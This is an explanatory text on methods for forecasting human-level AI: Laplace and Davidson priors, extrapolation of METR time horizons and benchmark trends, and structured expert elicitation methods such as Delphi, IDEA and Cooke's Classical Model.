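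The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed another well-known prior, with *a* and *b* both equal to ½. He wanted a rule that did not depend on how people express a chance. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that Laplace's even spread over probabilities is not an even spread over odds, so people who think in odds would start from a different belief. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is ½ divided by 65, or 0.8%, about half of Laplace's 1.5%. Multiplying the failure chances for 16 years, from 64.5/65 to 79.5/80, gives an 89.5% chance of no success by 2036, and so a 10.5% chance of success. But this prior also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and an 82% chance within the first ten years.

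The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile has an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in a 7.5-year period ending in 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%, and a prior that favours low rates more strongly gives 62%. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%, and the other prior gives 56%. For human-level AI there are no past events, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

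### Davidson's four inputs

The four inputs to Davidson's method are the first-trial probability, the number of virtual (imaginary) successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. He asks what someone would reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet succeeded.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson draws on four reference classes to set it.

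| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | Chance in the first year | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures | About 1 in 300 | Most informative |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten such projects should produce less than one success every 20 years | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
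| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two, and years of faster technological progress should count for more | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The third row uses farming and the industrial revolution, the two events behind the earlier figure of 0.02% a year. Weighting years by technological progress, instead of equally, raises the limit to almost 0.8%. The fourth class has the best data, but solving a conjecture is not much like building a general intelligence. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. (The explainer Epoch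 AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives 4% instead, but that is the resulting chance by 2036.)

The number of virtual successes, *a* in the beta prior, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 50 years of failure follow. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year drops to 1 in 150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1 in 600, which seems too large a drop, since 50 failures are hardly surprising if each year's chance was 1%. With ten, it drops only to 1 in 105, which would suit someone already confident about how hard the task is. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range changes the 4.2% estimate by less than one percentage point.

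The start date determines which failures count. An early date can produce a very low estimate. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, thousands of years of failure reduce the chance of success by 2036 to about 0.2%. But a year in ancient times brought far less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weights years by progress, population or economic growth, the period before 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 is then about 3%.

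Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, instead of as a calendar year. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, the result would be the same as with calendar years. He estimates that it has grown by 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 past years then count as about 159 trials and the 16 future years as about 40, and the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

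His last definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute, or number of calculations, that developers use for the largest AI system so far. Compute was growing even faster than the number of researchers, so this definition gives still higher estimates.

### From 1% to 28%

Davidson's estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 vary widely, depending on the inputs.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
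|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For the first two rows, the late start date is about 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable to someone with a billion dollars. For compute, counting starts only when developers first used as much computation on one system as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. The central and high compute estimates already give this late start half the weight.

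To get an overall estimate, Davidson gives a weight to each version of the model and to the possibility that human-level AI can never be built. Otherwise the probability of success, *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*), would approach 100% as *m* grows, making eventual success certain. Laplace's rule has the same flaw in the sunrise problem, where it gives zero probability to the claim that the sun will always rise. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses how the biologist Haldane and then Jeffreys fixed this by reserving some probability for such claims.

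Each year of failure shifts weight away from hypotheses that made early success likely. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 puts 20% on success being impossible and, if it is possible, gives it a 1 in 10 chance in the first year. After 64 years of failure, the weight on "impossible" has risen to 67%, and the chance of success by 2036 is 5.9%. If the first-year chance was instead 1 in 100, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 29%, so the chance by 2036 is slightly higher, at 6.3%, despite the lower starting chance.

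Davidson's overall estimates are 1% at the low end, 8% in the middle and 18% at the high end. The low estimate combines a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 with a 20% weight on impossibility and no compute-based trials. The high estimate combines a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 with late start dates and rapid growth in compute. All three are based on the same record of failure, so the spread comes entirely from judgements about the inputs.

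### Does a first trial make sense?

Critics object that AI research is not a series of trials with a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. A constant chance of success does describe Thomas Edison's search through thousands of possible filaments, but that search was only the last stage of a much longer development. If human-level AI was impossible with the computers of 1960, the failures of the 1960s are almost no evidence about the chance of success in the 2030s, and it's hard to say which year to count as the first trial.

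Davidson replies that a forecaster can choose a later start date. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if it is 1 in 300. So the objection has little effect on forecasters who already expected a long wait. He concedes that a start date is crude, since the real chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in a particular year.

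He also tested models in which success requires several separate achievements. The yearly chance of success in these models starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set them to give the same chance of success within the first 100 years as the simple model. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 in the simple model, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and to 6.9% for a hundred. Models in which the achievements must come in a fixed order also stayed within about a factor of two of the simple model after the first few decades. He concludes that the assumption of constant trials matters much less than the inputs.

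This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many steps remain, since those models allow that only one may be left. Davidson's appendix shows how much knowing more about the steps could matter. If three independent tasks all remain unsolved after 64 years of effort, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one method could solve all three, the chance would be close to 20%. The critics are therefore right that the model omits the most useful information, but Davidson left it out deliberately, to see what follows without it.

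Hindsight is a less obvious weakness. Davidson chose his first-trial probability in 2021, knowing that nobody had succeeded. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he accepts that this knowledge may have made his range too low. If so, the 64 years of failure count twice, once in the choice of the prior and again in the update.

Others worry that the same method would give a sizeable probability to almost anything, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that the inputs for alchemy would be very different, with a much earlier start date, more weight on it being impossible and hardly any researchers. The result does depend on choosing sensible inputs, and the formula doesn't rule out bad ones.

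### A starting point and its limits

Davidson offers his estimate as a starting point, which forecasters should adjust for other evidence. It is most useful for testing two common arguments. The first is that human-level AI must be very unlikely soon because researchers have failed for so long. In his model, 64 failures alone cannot lower the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5%. A forecaster who gives a lower figure has to argue that success was always likely to take many centuries, or bring in another kind of evidence. The second argument is that human-level AI must be almost here, and the long record of failure counts against that.

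The method suits events with no natural deadline and no close precedents of known length. It makes little sense for the next British general election, which has a legal deadline, or for the next iPhone once Apple has announced the release date.

It also ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021, this probably made the near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time were far from human-level. Davidson suggested that people who were sure the systems were that far off should assume no success before the end of 2025, which lowers his central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

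AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in 2025, but the years from 2021 to 2025 are five more failures in the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. They lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, as they would have if AI had made no progress. Compute-based trials reflect a little more of this progress, because larger training runs mean more trials, but a system that falls just short of human level still counts the same as any other failure. Davidson says the framework is less useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

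## Extending a trend instead of counting events

A forecaster counting AI gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025 would have found none, but AI scores had risen from 0 points in 2023 to 28 in 2024. Trend extrapolation uses records like these scores, so it can forecast an event that has never happened.

Forecasting an event by extending a trend assumes that whatever drove the trend, such as rising spending or better algorithms, will continue. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the drivers are, which makes the method easy to use but means the forecaster gets no warning when one stops. The method also assumes that reaching a certain level amounts to the event. That is simple for the Olympiad, where a gold medal is a number of points, but much less so for something like automating AI research. The Olympiad trend also rests on only two measurements. A straight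 line through the scores for 2023 and 2024 reaches 56 points in 2025, when the maximum is 42.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities on a scale of human working time, which has no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the system to succeed at a given rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself usually works several times faster.

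METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make *b* about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

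METR found that exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted the 50% horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a still steeper curve. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

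### One extrapolation and what happened

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and 255 days remained. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so a forecaster can use the same doubling times for both.

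| Doubling time | End of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April | End of 2026, starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (the historical rate) | 3.5 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 135 days (the rate in 2025) | 5.6 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 110 days (METR's rate as of November 2026) | 7.5 hours | 13.8 hours |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The expert and superforecaster medians are almost exactly what the historical rate implies, although progress had been faster for more than a year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This result passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two, with more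 than seven months left in the forecast period. The table's last column shows how much one new measurement can change an extrapolation.

Forecasters who allowed for faster progress also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast, made when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. At slightly less than two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

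*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess.

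LEAP asked about horizons at 80% success, which are shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers 80% horizons from models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. His figures imply roughly six to nine hours for recent OpenAI and Google models. He gets 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, but that would require more than three doublings in the four months after METR's May result, which is hard to reconcile with METR's own doubling time. Even on the lower figures, the panel's medians were too low by a factor of about two.

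### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a broader test. It invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

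| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
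| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25% while people were still answering. The median answer was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a best score of 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%.

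The median forecast was further off on Cybench than on the other four benchmarks. Many respondents who explained their answers did not extend a trend and said only that the tasks seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because they might attract scrutiny. Only a few dozen people gave reasons, so this is modest evidence that extending the trend would have worked better.

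Revenue was harder to forecast because the data were sparse and out of date. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the organisers' current figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was already about $6.4 billion, and it then grew 4.8-fold. The old starting figure and the underestimate of growth each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple each year, but even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

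The last column is a rough guide to overconfidence. All the revenue ranges are checked against the same outcome, so one surprise can make many of them miss. Still, only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the true value, compared with 77% to 87% for every benchmark except Cybench.

Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. This is the opposite of the usual view that enthusiasts overrate AI's practical importance.

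AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a second edition, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Final scoring isn't possible until the year ends.

### Growth rates as inputs to a larger model

Forecasters can also extend trends in the inputs to AI development and use the results in a model. Epoch AI did this in 2023 with its Direct Approach model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI defines this as a year when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Two of the model's inputs are growth in spending on the largest training run and growth in algorithmic efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computation a task needs.

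Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced Epoch's trend-based values with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament and ran the model again.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
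| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival year of transformative AI in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Changing only these inputs moves the median arrival year by up to 29 years. The forecasters themselves expected transformative AI even later. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave a median answer of 3.75%.

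The efficiency forecasts were about image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, above the superforecasters' whole range. Some of them argued that such a fast rate is hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average. One team noted that extending the trend would give a total improvement of 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030.

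Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was only $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million, no higher than the 2023 estimate. Tournament teams had argued that the cost of the largest run had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of text to train on.

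The long-range comparison counts less against the forecasters, because their rates of spending growth are averages from 2024 to 2050, and Epoch's top rate could not last that long. Spending of $60 million that grew by 91% a year would exceed $1,000 trillion after 26 years, roughly ten times the world's yearly output. The superforecasters were right to expect a slowdown at some point, but they expected it too early.

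### Where trends break

A benchmark can't measure further progress once systems solve nearly all of it. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. Any trend in percentages has to flatten near the top, but this is hard to predict because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth. METR declined to fit such a curve to its time horizons because, with only the early part to go on, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

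Time horizons can in principle grow without limit, but METR can measure them only as far as its tasks allow. In January 2026, it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR 2026). Cotra reports that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal says most of their human completion times are estimates. The trend's latest points therefore depend partly on guesses about how long people would take.

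Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of two on the LEAP question without misjudging AI progress. Estimates of growth rates are more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

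Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has even steps like those of a thermometer. If so, a straight trend line is weaker evidence that the trend will continue, because its straightness depends partly on the scale.

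Inputs can stop growing, as spending on the largest training runs once did. One tournament team calculated that a run would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021 to keep up with an earlier trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million to train. According to a similar argument in early 2026, time horizons were growing unusually fast because developers were devoting a rising share of their computation to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Growth would have to slow once that share was large. It may yet slow, but time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold every year.

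Trends can also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. If METR is right, AI progress is now speeding up further AI progress, and a forecaster who extends the old rate will underestimate future progress.

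A score can rise without bringing the event of interest much closer. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people who set the human times had little background knowledge of each task, so a one-week task is one that would take a newcomer a week. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can readily use reinforcement learning.

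AI performance has lagged on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had fallen clearly below it a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its benchmark index.

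Naam makes the most direct comparison, using data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff give to AI. Faisal reports Naam's 80% horizons for these tasks as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons Naam infers from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would expect from extrapolating METR's chart or from the AI 2027 scenario, which is built on time horizons. Naam discusses the comparison's weaknesses. Some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may be further ahead.

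Forecasters would rather extend the companies' internal figures, which are more closely related to the automation of AI research than METR's are, but OpenAI's series covers only a few months, while METR's goes back to 2019. A forecaster who uses METR's trend therefore has to estimate the gap between what METR measures and the automation of AI research, and Naam's figures suggest that this gap is widening.

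## Structured expert judgment: how it is done and tested

No past data show how far the time horizons METR measures are from the level needed to automate AI research, but forecasters can ask experts. Structured expert judgment does this under fixed rules.

An opinion survey puts the same questions to many people, usually once, and reports the spread of answers. Respondents interpret unclear questions for themselves, and nobody checks how well they judge uncertainty. An open forecasting platform such as Metaculus lets anyone forecast and revise, and scores everybody once the outcome is known. Those scores are good evidence of skill, but only on questions that resolve soon enough. A structured panel is smaller than either, and its organisers choose the members for their knowledge of the subject. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification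 and weighting*, advise against trying to measure uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply.

### Delphi and IDEA

The oldest structured method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount.

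A coordinator sends the question to each expert separately and collects their answers and reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers, often by taking the median. Since the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can't defer to the most senior person, and they can change their minds without embarrassment. The answers usually move closer together, but that alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also move towards the middle when they have learned nothing new.

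The IDEA protocol is a modern version of Delphi that does not aim for agreement. Its name stands for its four steps.

1. Investigate: each expert researches the question and answers it privately.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group its answers without names, and the experts compare evidence and clear up what the question means.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second answers with a formula, often a simple average.

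For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The organisers rescale every range to the same confidence, usually 80%. If an expert's best guess is 3 and she is 50% confident that the truth lies between 2 and 6, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives a new range of 1.4 to 7.8. She sees the new range before the second round and can change it.

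*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the method in which 76 participants, divided into eight groups, answered 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The correct answers would be known within months. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, observers would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef, and the true figure was 0.14. During the discussion, one participant changed an estimate from 60 to 0.6. Another, who had misremembered where the reef was, lowered a best guess to 4.

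The groups' averages almost always beat individuals, and discussion improved both. The averages' advantage is partly arithmetic, since the error of an average guess can never exceed the average error of the guesses. But that doesn't guarantee that the average will beat most of the individuals, as it did here. Participants' professional background did not clearly predict how well they did in the first round, so the organisers could not have used it to pick the best ones in advance. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, more confident people are also no more accurate on average.

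The reef study was small. Eighteen participants dropped out before the second round, and one question never resolved because the agency changed how it counted stranded turtles. The participants could also look up earlier measurements of many of the quantities, which forecasters of unprecedented events can't do.

### Cooke's Classical Model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method that gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. In a study of food-borne illness, for example, Cooke and his colleagues asked 48 experts how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella* (the answer was 200).

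For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall into each outer bin and about 45% into each inner bin.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the two scores. For the calibration score, analysts compare the share *s* of true answers in each bin with the expected share *p*. They calculate

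*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions and an empty bin counts as zero. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. Analysts take this from a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Experts get a higher information score for giving narrower ranges. For each question, analysts take an interval that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a 10% margin at each end. A bin with probability *p* that takes up a share *r* of that interval adds *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) to the score. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores zero. The analysts average each expert's information score over all the questions, multiply it by the expert's calibration score and make the expert's weight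 proportional to the product. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's middle 90% range is centred in the interval and covers the same share of it on every question.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
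| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Share of the interval in the 90% range | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off at 0.05 | 44% | 56% | 0% |

For Ben, the sum over the bins is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.183, so *T* is 20 × 0.183 = 3.66. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that high 30% of the time. Cara is far too sure of herself. Six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, which should have missed only one, and the ranges being very narrow can't make up for that.

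The experts then forecast the quantity of interest. If Ana's distribution gives a 30% chance that it exceeds a dangerous level, Ben's 10% and Cara's 1%, the weighted forecast is 19%, compared with 14% for a plain average.

But with only ten questions, a single answer can change the weights a lot. If one of the two true answers below Ben's range had instead been above it, his calibration would have matched Ana's, and his weight would have risen from 56% to 78%. In practice, the analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, which can make the weights change even more.

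### Do performance weights help?

Experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 panels with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters would fail a test of calibration at the usual 5% level. To see whether luck could explain the differences between experts, they randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled versions, compared with about 2.5 panels expected from luck alone.

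It is hard to show that weighting experts by performance improves forecasts, because the true values of the quantities being forecast usually remain unknown. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, to set the weights and the others to test them. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and Cooke (2008) called it the most important in Clemen's critique. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the forecast on the missing question.

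Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the remaining 20% to test those weights, averaging the results over every possible split. With ten seed questions there are 45 splits. Their 33 panels had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions.

| Test | Panels | Performance weights beat equal weights |
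|---|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke, same questions for weighting and testing | 33 | 32 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% for weighting and 20% for testing | 33 | 26 |
| Colson and Cooke, with 40 older panels and splits of every size | 73 | 54 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% and 20% on an enlarged set | 49 | 42 |

If performance weights and equal weights were equally good, performance weights would still win at least 9 of 14 panels about 21% of the time, so Clemen's result is weak evidence either way. They would win at least 26 of 33 panels only about once in 1,000 times. Other researchers, leaving out one question at a time, found an advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

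Colson and Cooke argue that tests that leave out one question at a time are biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%, the correct answer. If the analysts leave out one tails, the remaining tosses favour heads by one, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast becomes 68% heads, so it gives the missing tails only 32%. Leaving out a heads causes the same error in reverse.

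Another objection, raised in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), is that scoring a forecast by calibration times information may favour weights based on that same product. This matters because performance weights did better on information but worse on calibration. On questions that had not set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because their forecasts were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. For a catastrophe whose probability lies in the tail of the distribution, narrower ranges may not justify the loss of calibration.

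A simpler measure is the distance between the middle of the forecast and the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians missed by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted forecast, and by 1.46 times as much as an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In the *Salmonella* example, the plain average of medians was 533, while the other two methods came close to 200.

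The gain from performance weights also depends on who is on the panel. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the weights roughly doubled the combined score on new questions, but otherwise they raised it by only about 20%. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 100% depending on which 13 questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues accept that the tests support the general method but not any particular set of weights.

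### Why AI is a hard case

A good seed question is close to the question of interest and has an answer the experts don't know. Cooke and colleagues often take seed questions from unpublished measurements. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) could use past price changes as seed questions and then ask about future ones. AI specialists quickly learn of new benchmark results, so analysts would have to use companies' unpublished results or wait some months for new ones.

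Such questions would also not be independent. If progress were faster than experts expected, many true answers would fall in their top bins together, and experts who had misjudged only the pace would seem to have misjudged many things. Calleo calculates that, in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent questions. In simulations with related questions, the standard calibration test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

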